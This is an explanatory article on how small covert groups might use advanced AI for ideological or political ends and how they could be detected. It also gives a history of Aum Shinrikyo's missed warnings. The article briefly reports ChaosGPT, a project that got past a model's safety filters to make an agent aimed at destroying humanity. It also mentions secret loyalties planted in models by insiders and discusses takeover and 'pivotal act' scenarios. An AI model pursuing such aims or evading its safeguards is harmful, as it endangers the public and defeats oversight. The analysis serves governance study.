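# Small secret groups using advanced AI for political or ideological ends, and how they could be detected

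## What the problem is and the background it needs

The use of advanced AI by small secret groups for political or ideological ends is a problem in AI governance, the study of how societies can direct and restrain AI. People who wanted to remake a society against its will have always needed many helpers, who could refuse, quit or reveal the plan. AI models now do a growing share of skilled work. If they replace some of those helpers, a group can attempt more than its numbers would once have allowed, and fewer people can expose it. Governments, AI companies and chip sellers may each see part of what such a group does. The practical problem is to recognise the group from this partial evidence before it acts.

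### What a covert group is

A covert group is a small organisation, or a faction inside a larger one, that hides its aims, its members or its use of AI from the public and the authorities. A non-economic goal is any aim other than profit, such as political power or religious ends. It can also come from a belief that AI ought to replace humanity, or that only the group can save humanity from AI.

The groups that cause concern are the few that fit the definition and also mean to impose their aims on people who never agreed to them. Neither half of the definition makes a group dangerous. Dissidents under a dictatorship hide their membership for good reason, most religious orders care little about profit, and many people would rather their employer didn't know how much they use AI.

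Most organisations that might misuse AI have goals that restrain them. A company wants revenue, so it has to tell customers what it has built. Its shareholders expect accounts, a regulator can fine it, and its managers will usually drop a project that loses money year after year. A group that sells nothing avoids nearly all of these constraints. Fines do little to deter people who expect the present order to end soon, and a loss-making project can continue for as long as a donor is willing to fund it or the members' savings last.

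Criminal gangs are secretive and break the law, but their pursuit of money exposes them, because victims complain and the proceeds have to be laundered. They also need society to keep working, since they live off it. A state programme can be as secret as a covert group and as indifferent to profit, but it has territory and a government that other governments can threaten, while a covert group may own nothing that anyone could retaliate against. Foreign intelligence services are also probably watching the state programme already.

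Small secret groups still face some restraints. Members can go to prison, lose their nerve or fall out with each other, and the group still has to get money, equipment and recruits from outside. These groups can also overlap with businesses and governments. A sect can run real businesses, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan before its nerve-gas attacks, and a faction in a ministry can spend the state's budget, so an investigator learns more from a group's purpose than from its legal form.

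### Models, chips and agents

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training produces these numbers from data by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs improve. For the strongest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips. Their processing power is called compute, and a common unit for it is the H100-equivalent, the power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The unit lets an analyst give the total compute of a building with different kinds of chips as one number.

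Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less compute than training it. Amazon's Ergo model, released on December 1, 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.1 terabytes, so just holding the model in memory takes fourteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Two ordinary eight-chip servers are enough for that and would fit in a back room, while a training site for a model of that class would not.

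Most leading developers keep their weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet, so they can see what customers ask for, refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model, such as Ergo, is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer can't see how those copies are used and can't withdraw the files once they are released.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents matter more here than chatbots, which give advice, because an agent can do some of the work that a conspirator would otherwise have to entrust to another person.

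### Four ways to get advanced AI

A covert group can rent access to a model from an AI company or from a cloud provider that resells it. The group can then use the best public models immediately, with almost no equipment of its own. This leaves a trace in the provider's account details, payment records and stored requests.

The group can instead download an open-weight model. So many people do this for ordinary reasons that the download is nearly useless as a sign of a secret group. The remaining evidence is the chips the group bought or rented and the electricity those chips use.

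A third route is to train a model or steal one. Training a frontier model (one as capable as the best on public sale) from scratch leaves more evidence than any other option, in chip orders, power supply and the hiring of scarce engineers. It is also the least plausible option for a small group. Stealing a model avoids those costs but requires breaking into the victim's network, where unusual access and a very large outbound data transfer can reveal the theft.

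Finally, a group can take control of a model from inside an AI company or a government. Its members already have passes and passwords, so the signs of their activity are internal, such as access logs, unexplained compute use, and anything odd that colleagues notice. Insiders may have access to models that the company has not released. They may also be able to give a model a secret loyalty, which is a deliberately instilled, undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests.

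Renting access to a provider's model gives a group a more powerful model than it could download, but less privacy, because the provider can monitor its use. A group can also switch routes or use several together. It might naturally rent access until the provider closes its account and then move to a downloaded model, at which point a search limited to customer records would lose track of it.

A human source, meaning an informer, defector, infiltrator or whistleblower who reports on a group from within, can turn up on any of the four routes. Innocent people also leave the other kinds of trace, so searching for those traces can produce false alarms, which are innocent people, accounts or sites that a detection method flags. The number to expect depends on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everything that is checked. Covert groups of the dangerous kind are presumably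 very rare, and when the base rate is that low, even a careful method turns up mostly false alarms.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

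The 27 hours is how long the work would take a person. When an agent succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster. The person in this comparison is new to the project, like a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. Success "half the time" is also an average across tasks on which the agent's reliability can vary widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So a group that reruns its agent on failed tasks will succeed on some of them but not others.

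The figure is not exact either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor holds for the newest figure, 27 hours could be 12 or 62.

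The bigger limitation for judging covert groups is the choice of tasks. METR draws them mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents do worse on messier work where no program can score the answer. METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon measures work similar to breaking into a computer network, so the 27-hour figure is very weak evidence of whether AI would help a group win over a general or choose the right week for a coup.

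The models described so far are ones a group would have to rent. Open-weight models are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a public proprietary model had matched each open-weight model's score on a common index of capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap may be wider if private models are counted, since, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores with them earlier.

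The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the level the best proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch was reporting this gap by October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, so it may have narrowed since.

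If task length doubles every 3.6 months and an open-weight model trails by three months, its horizon should be a little over half the frontier's, or about 15 hours. With a lag of seven months, it would be about 7 hours. These estimates are rough because the lags and horizons come from different tests. Still, they suggest that expelling a suspicious customer sets the group back by a few months of AI progress, while the provider can no longer monitor it. The lag also gives defenders some notice, since they can expect privately run models to match what rented models can do today within about half a year.

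### Where the idea comes from

In chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked whether a single project, perhaps a small one, could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and whether intelligence agencies would detect it in advance. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take over the world.

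In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a LessWrong reading group, readers debated whether a small group could come to dominate the world. One reader offered Cortés and Pizarro as precedents, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease was a major cause of the Spaniards' success and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI attempting conquest would also find local allies. The group also discussed the Manhattan Project, which might have let the United States dominate the world for a time. But the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and KatjaGrace doubted that any small group could have achieved dominance that way.

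Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used rough numbers to explain why he doubted that a small group with advanced AI could overpower the rest of the world. If AI made a team with a billion-dollar budget 10,000 times as productive, the team would produce the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a group needn't outproduce everyone, since it could aim at a narrow target, such as the armed forces of the leading countries, or steal. Christiano thought theft was unlikely to succeed, because AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, and a firm that grew rich on it was more likely to have its property seized than to seize other people's. He would change his mind if capabilities jumped quickly and took most of the world by surprise,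 because a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then suddenly hold most of what mattered.

Whether a small group could take over the world still depends on whether AI makes a fast and unexpected jump. But a group could seize one government, or kill a great many people, without coming anywhere near a decisive strategic advantage, so a confident "no" to Bostrom's question would not rule out these harms. Bostrom also asked about a project that makes its own breakthrough, whereas a covert group can now build on someone else's, because capable models can be bought or downloaded for free.

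Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* suggests that openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. The evidence so far supports this, since open-weight models lag only slightly behind the most advanced ones and so keep everyone else close to the frontier. But a covert group can use the same models, and Bostrom noted that software costs almost nothing to copy. His later "vulnerable world" hypothesis considers the possibility that some technology might let a few people devastate civilisation.

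By 2025, small groups had become a matter of national security strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, discusses "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It argues that great powers can deter one another because each can sabotage a rival's data centres if the rival makes a bid for dominance. For terrorists, it proposes keeping dangerous capabilities out of their hands, as governments have tried to do with uranium.

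Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track advanced chips and stop smuggling, that developers guard their weights against theft, and that AI companies detect and block malicious use, much as firms that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens. These measures cover three of the four routes, training, theft and renting, fairly well. Downloading is harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight AI raises the risk, and chip controls are less effective against a group that needs two servers than against one that needs thousands of chips.

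The definition of a rogue actor also focuses on outsiders who lack advanced AI and must be kept from getting it. Hendrycks and colleagues do list insider threats and "ideological leaks" among the problems of guarding a company's secrets. But a faction that already works inside the company can use the model where it is, without smuggling chips or leaking anything.

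## Deciding which groups to look for

Nobody can investigate every secretive organisation that uses AI, so a search has to start with some idea of which groups might be dangerous. The best starting point is a group's aim, because it affects what help the group needs and where it leaves traces. A sect that hopes to kill most of humanity needs help with biology or chemistry, and may leave traces in laboratory orders and in its questions to a model. A clique that wants to run a country has little use for biology or chemistry, and is more likely to leave traces in a ministry's access logs.

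### Earlier lists of dangerous actors

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives an early list of eleven kinds of actors who might build a malevolent AI on purpose: militaries, governments, corporations, "villains" who want to take over the world, hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking suicide by AI, psychopaths who want a place in history, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical AI safety researchers who need to justify their funding. Only the cults, the villains and perhaps some of the hackers are covert groups with a non-economic goal. Corporations and criminals mainly want money, states have territory to lose, and the depressed people and psychopaths would presumably act alone. The list doesn't include anyone who would build a dangerous AI in order to save the world.

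*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) comes closer to including such people. It discusses who might release a powerful AI to act outside human control. Some would do it to cause harm, but others might believe in speeding up technology or think that AIs deserve the same freedoms as humans. Someone who wanted to free a beloved chatbot companion wouldn't regard that as an attack.

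*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends it. The categories are unintentional omnicide, and omnicide intended by a state, an institution, a small number of individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first of them.

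That scheme is tidy but hard to use in a search. A faction acting through a ministry could count as a state. A group that wiped out humanity while trying to save it would count as unintentional, as would the taxonomy's scenario of robots gradually crowding people out of the economy. A coup that killed a few hundred people would not fit anywhere in it. The taxonomy is more helpful in explaining why a small group might want everyone dead. It lists vengeance for evils such as genocide or environmental harm, a "fresh start" for AI without human flaws, an end to suffering, and the feeling of power over others.

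For detection, it makes more sense to sort by aim. The traces below are inferences from what each kind of group would need.

| Aim | What the group would want from AI | Where traces would probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| Bring about the end of the world | Help with weapons that kill very many people | AI service records, laboratory purchases |
| Have AI replace humanity | A powerful model free of safeguards and human control | Stolen or altered weights, large amounts of compute |
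| Overturn a social order by violence | Propaganda, cyberattacks, planning | AI service records, recruitment, manifestos |
| Take political power | Surveillance, persuasion, control of officials or armed forces | Access logs and unexplained compute use inside a company or ministry |
| Save the world by a drastic act | A model strong enough to stop everyone else's AI | Unusual activity inside a leading AI developer |

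A group can have more than one of these aims. For example, a sect might want to take over a state before the apocalypse it expects. An investigator who finds one kind of trace should therefore still check for the others.

### Sects and terrorist movements

Many religions teach that the world will end, and nearly all their believers are content to wait. The dangerous sects are those that believe they should help end it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. Its nerve gas gave it some of the means to do so, long before AI could have helped. None of the three works above names a sect that now combines such a belief with advanced AI.

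Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, left an unusually clear statement of belief for a terrorist. His manifesto, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, begins, "The Industrial Revolution and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race." Kaczynski carried out bombings for nearly twenty years. He had the belief and some means of killing, but he worked alone.

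AI has since become a main target for people with similar views. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes years of mostly low-profile attacks on AI infrastructure and the people associated with it. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that two months later, police thought the suspect might have had help and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. The charges were still unproven in July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

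Anti-technology extremists threaten AI companies, but a search for covert users of AI may not find many of them, because people who hate the technology have a reason to avoid it and don't need it to carry out a firebombing. Violent movements that target a government or another people don't have that reason to avoid AI, so providers are more likely to find them among their customers.

### People who want AI to replace humanity

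Some of the best-known statements of this belief come from prominent people in the field. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Google co-founder Larry Page regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control over them. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has written that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and that this is okay. Richard Sutton, another leading AI scientist, says that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, writes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that some groups have the stated objective of seeing superintelligent AI replace humanity as the dominant entity, though he doesn't name them.

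Page helped found one of the few companies able to train a frontier model, so he comes about as close as anyone discussed here to having both the belief and the means. But expecting AI to succeed humanity, or even welcoming it, is very different from working in secret to force it to happen. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss these views under "accelerationism", the wish to develop AI as fast as possible and with few restrictions. Many people who want faster progress presumably want cures and cheap energy for humans to benefit from. Counting accelerationists would therefore greatly overstate how many people want humanity gone.

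ChaosGPT had the opposite combination, an explicit aim but almost no means of achieving it. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it couldn't make workable long-term plans or hack computers. Its creator may not have been serious.

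Critch and Tsimerman cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as an example of a group that has openly called for human extinction. The movement asks people to stop having children and doesn't propose to kill anyone, and the taxonomy explicitly leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. The movement gives an investigator no reason to act, even though its belief sounds as extreme as any in this section.

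### Cliques seeking political power

A clique that wants power has little reason to publish its beliefs. Bengio suggests that its members might justify themselves by saying they fear an opponent will use superintelligent AI to take power first. Whoever controlled such a system might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI could let an ever smaller group control a population without enlisting millions of officials.

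Neither work names a clique that has tried this. But insiders at a leading AI company or in a government may already have the means and lack only the intention. Searching for extreme language would probably miss any who formed that intention, since they may sound like other ambitious executives or officials.

### Saving the world by a drastic act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, believes that superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone. His writing is the best-known source for the idea of a "pivotal act", which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes as one large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one.

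The argument begins with a careful developer that builds a very powerful AI and manages to control it. Because chips are everywhere and methods spread, a less careful developer will build something similar within months or years and lose control of it. Building only weak, harmless AI doesn't help, because it wouldn't stop the less careful developer. The careful developer therefore has to use its AI to stop all the others, and any AI strong enough for that is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky's example of such a "pivotal act" was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run AI. He gave it as a rough indication of how much power would be required and said he wasn't advocating it.

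Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the omnicide taxonomy, agrees that humanity needs to change course, but he doesn't want a single organisation to force the change. He argues that the intention does harm even before anyone acts on it. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear that it could go wrong and destroy the world, so they will hurry to get there first. The organisation would also need staff who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would then have to worry that one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

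Critch also thinks that developers could instead demonstrate their AI's abilities to influential outsiders, well before it could overpower anyone, and win support for regulation. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. In his example, they would build a worldwide network of devices that disable computers running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied that this only sounded less frightening because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. A commenter on Critch's earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. The commenter pointed out that the world hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though that risk was much easier to understand, and thought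 a group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. About a year later, the same commenter conceded that governments had moved at least slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

Another participant doubted that acting alone was easier. Once the group had destroyed the world's chips, every government would be its enemy and would rebuild the factories. The group would have to defeat their armed forces and then govern, or at least control the governments that remained. It would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that could deliver this safely might be almost as hard to build as one that was safe for every purpose. This seems right, and it makes a successful pivotal act by a small group very unlikely, though a failed attempt could still do enormous damage.

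Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously argued that AI developers should carry out a pivotal act, but he wrote in 2022 that no successful AI lab was oriented towards doing so. Yudkowsky later titled an essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. So the people known to support such an act have mostly lacked the means, and none of these sources identifies a covert group with both the belief and the means.

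That could change with little warning. One participant in the discussion of Critch's post proposed that good people who happen to end up with an AI capable of a pivotal act should use it. Someone who agrees may have no plan for an investigator to discover until the AI exists. The term "pivotal act" may itself encourage this thinking. A critic in the discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term because it nudges people towards "heroic actions", which rarely make complex systems safer.

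### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every group means well, the chance of a disastrous mistake grows with the number of groups able to make it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all want the common good and can each decide alone to take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, most will probably recognise this, but a single actor who doesn't may still take it.

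They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is the person most likely to have overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders may think the winner paid too much.

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but one was enough: Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer parallel to the pivotal act. In 1939 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues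 leave open whether he had been wrong to speak.

Their model gives the step a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N actors estimates this value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor then wrongly approves a harmful step with probability p = 1 − F(−V). If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one actor approves it is:

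P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

Suppose that ten groups could each carry out a drastic act, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 40%. With twenty groups, it would be about 64%.

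The 40% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same essays and talk to the same people will tend to be wrong together. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of anyone acting would fall to 5%, but if one group acted, all ten would. The calculation also assumes that every group that misjudges the act goes through with it. If only one in ten did, because the others lacked the nerve or the equipment, each group's chance would be 0.5% and the total just under 5%. The inputs are illustrative, so 40% isn't a forecast, but the model shows how the risk can rise as more groups gain the ability to act, even if none becomes more reckless.

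Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence, or defer to the law or a majority vote. They could also assume they are the most optimistic of all those who could act, and so require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, this threshold rises from zero for a single actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four, measured in standard deviations of the error in their estimates.

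A covert group can't easily share its evidence or hold a vote with the people it is hiding from, but it can still imagine how the vote would go, as the paper also suggests. Many such groups would probably expect to lose, which may be why they are hiding.

A serious objection is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. An essay on LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote on Ellsberg's leak could have included outsiders. They accept that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

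Ellsberg's leak gave the public information and left it free to decide what to do. A pivotal act would take that decision away.

### How much a stated belief reveals

It is very hard to count the people who hold these beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues include sociopaths and psychopaths, whom they put at around 3% of the population, among the "sizable groups" who may want to unleash AI to cause harm. That would be about 240 million people worldwide, and hardly any of them can be planning to do so. Surveys don't help much with rarer beliefs. If one person in a million wanted AI to exterminate humanity, a survey of 10,000 people would probably find none of them, and a few respondents who said yes as a joke would make the estimate far too high.

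Talk of extinction is also common among people who break no laws. After the attack on Altman's home, journalists questioned Pause AI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against the development of advanced AI. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that the suspect had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's chat server and had asked on Stop AI's forum whether "speaking about violence" would get him banned. It also says that his manifesto closely resembled the language of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A search for such language could therefore flag campaigners, safety researchers and the head of a leading AI company. The suspect's question about violence was a much more specific warning sign.

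A critic of the campaigners, quoted in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even without explicit calls for violence. That is plausible, and it's a reason to take notice when someone on the edge of a movement starts asking about violence, but it doesn't justify treating the other members as suspects.

Since beliefs are such weak evidence, it often makes sense to start with who has the means to act. Far fewer people have access to an AI company's unreleased models than hold apocalyptic opinions, so investigators looking for power-seeking cliques and would-be rescuers have a short list of places to check. They have no such list for sects and terrorists, who can rent or download what they need. For those groups, investigators have to rely more on conduct, such as an attempt to obtain a pathogen, or on a warning from someone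 who knows the people involved.

Lawful movements can provide such warnings. *You can't trust violence*, another LessWrong post, describes how its writer called AI companies' security teams after a former leader of Stop AI indicated that he might turn violent against OpenAI and then disappeared. The writer says that people worried about extinction from AI have been solidly opposed to violence. Investigators can expect fewer such calls if they treat all of these people as potential terrorists.

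## What past secret groups show about signs missed and noticed

Parents, neighbours and lawyers complained to the Japanese police about Aum Shinrikyo for more than five years before the sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Aum is the best-documented covert group to have sought weapons of mass destruction for religious ends, so its history helps show what investigators could have noticed and when. Because Aum was also a very strange group, this section includes three shorter cases for comparison, to help identify which of its features were peculiar to it: a commune that poisoned voters in Oregon, a church that planted spies in the US government, and a Masonic lodge with members at the top of the Italian state.

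Much of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons work comes from the people who did it. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) drew on letters from and interviews with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the second edition, *オウム真理教* (2012), they caution that the prisoners had gaps in their memories and spoke from their own points of view. The prison limited each interview to an hour and allowed no recordings, and the head of the biological programme would not talk to the researchers.

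### A dozen people inside a sect of 10,000

Aum began in 1984 as a small yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, at first taught that spiritual training could avert a coming catastrophe. Later he taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes this change as gradual. (He worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, so the two accounts are not independent.)

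Aum had about 1,300 members in July 1987, 4,000 by the end of 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Those who took vows cut off their families and gave Aum everything they owned. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts its assets at $1 billion. Aum used a dummy company when it acquired land for a compound in the village of Namino in 1990, and later bought chemicals through front companies.

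Asahara lectured at universities, and many of his followers came from them. The leaders most involved in the weapons programmes included a physicist from a steel company's research department, a doctor, a chemist with a master's degree, and a graduate student who had worked on the genetics of viruses. Another leader had left Japan's space agency after a month to join the sect. Little in their backgrounds would have alarmed an investigator, except perhaps that several had given up good careers to join a commune.

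According to Bleek, about a dozen people personally carried out the killings and attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production buildings, probably often without knowing what they were making. Reader (2009), a scholar of religion, also writes that most members knew nothing of the chemical weapons. But Danzig and colleagues found that keeping the work secret among a few leaders greatly limited the skills the programmes could draw on, a shortage that AI might now ease.

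The dozen also had strong reasons to stay silent. In September 1988 a follower drowned during training, and the leaders secretly burned his body because the news would have hurt Aum's bid for legal recognition as a religion. The dead man's friend, Shuji Taguchi, knew about the cover-up. When he decided to leave the sect, five leaders strangled him on Asahara's orders. One of the five later told a court that Asahara always assigned each crime to several people, who then watched one another.

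### The warnings before Tokyo

In 1989 parents told the police that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting recruits and their relatives. Parents' protests also led the Tokyo government to turn down Aum's application to become a religious corporation, a status that brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Aum's members confronted officials, held demonstrations and threatened to sue the governor, and in August the government gave in and approved the application.

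That October a weekly magazine began a seven-part series on the sect, which drew hundreds of calls from affected families. The families formed an association with a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, who discovered that Aum had invented its claim that Kyoto University had found special DNA in Asahara's blood. On November 4 six sect members broke into Sakamoto's home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son.

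Relatives of the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto found an Aum badge in his home. His wallet was untouched, and there was no trace of a burglary. The police took sixteen days to visit the sect, and by then Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. The case remained unsolved for nearly six years. One of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, ran away the year after the killings with $1.5 million of the sect's money, then demanded part of it from Asahara in return for keeping quiet. He could have been the informant the police needed.

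Aum ran candidates in the general election of February 1990 and lost badly. Asahara received only 1,783 votes. The group then used trucks to spray what it hoped was a deadly toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. The liquid was probably harmless. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the spraying.

In the autumn, police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over the purchase of land. The officers didn't know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant there, but the group's leaders assumed a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not take up biological weapons again until 1992. The fraud case therefore delayed the biological programme by more than a year, although the police didn't know it existed.

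In June 1993 Aum tried to spread anthrax from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo. About 100 people complained of fumes, and some birds and pets apparently died. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, when analysis showed a harmless strain of anthrax bacteria used in vaccines. An earlier test would have given police good reason to question the sect. Three months after the complaints, two members pleaded guilty in Australia to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aeroplane.

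Lawyers for the sect's victims say that in April 1994 they told police in Kanagawa, the prefecture where Sakamoto had lived, that Asahara was preaching about the nerve gas sarin. In June, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near where three judges in a land case against the sect were staying. Seven people died and hundreds were injured. All three judges fell ill and the verdict was delayed, as Aum had intended. Suspicion first fell on a former chemical salesman, although nothing in his house could have produced the gas.

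Two weeks later a strong smell spread around Aum's compound near Mount Fuji. The sect refused to let the police in, and the police did not pursue the matter. Aum was worried enough to destroy the truck it had used in Matsumoto. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggests that losing this tested equipment may have led Aum to use a cruder method in Tokyo.

Soil taken near the compound in November contained a chemical residue linked to sarin, and the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the finding on New Year's Day 1995. That month Kyle Olson, an American weapons expert, described Matsumoto as a terrorist rehearsal and predicted that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway, but he did not name the group. In February Aum kidnapped and killed a notary, and the police prepared to search its buildings. Aum's leaders found out about the planned search, and on March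 20 they attacked trains converging on Tokyo's government district, hoping to disrupt the investigation. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 needed treatment.

### Why the police did not act sooner

Aum's legal status made officials reluctant to act against it. Responsibility was also divided, because the Sakamoto family disappeared in one prefecture, the Matsumoto attack took place in another, and the compound was in a third. The prefectural police forces shared little information, so each had only part of the evidence. After the subway attack, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack*, Japan gave local police more freedom to handle crimes that crossed prefectural borders. It also passed a law against making or possessing sarin.

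Danzig and colleagues call the policing clearly lax, but they also warn against expecting too much of intelligence agencies. Even years later, with the perpetrators talking, it was hard to establish what Aum had intended and what it could do. Anyone judging this at the time would have had only part of the evidence, and might well have drawn the wrong conclusion.

This is a fair defence against the charge that the police should have foreseen a nerve-gas attack, but a much weaker defence of how they handled the kidnappings and murders. They could have followed up a badge at the home of a missing family without any theory about Aum's weapons, and a serious murder inquiry would have put several leaders of the weapons programmes under suspicion in 1989. The CNAS study also found that even intermittent police attention, or just the expectation of it, seriously hindered the weapons work.

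Japan has since kept Aum's successors under close surveillance, which is far easier than recognising a new dangerous group. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022) reports that the authorities renewed this surveillance for a seventh time in January 2021.

### A poisoning that looked like bad hygiene

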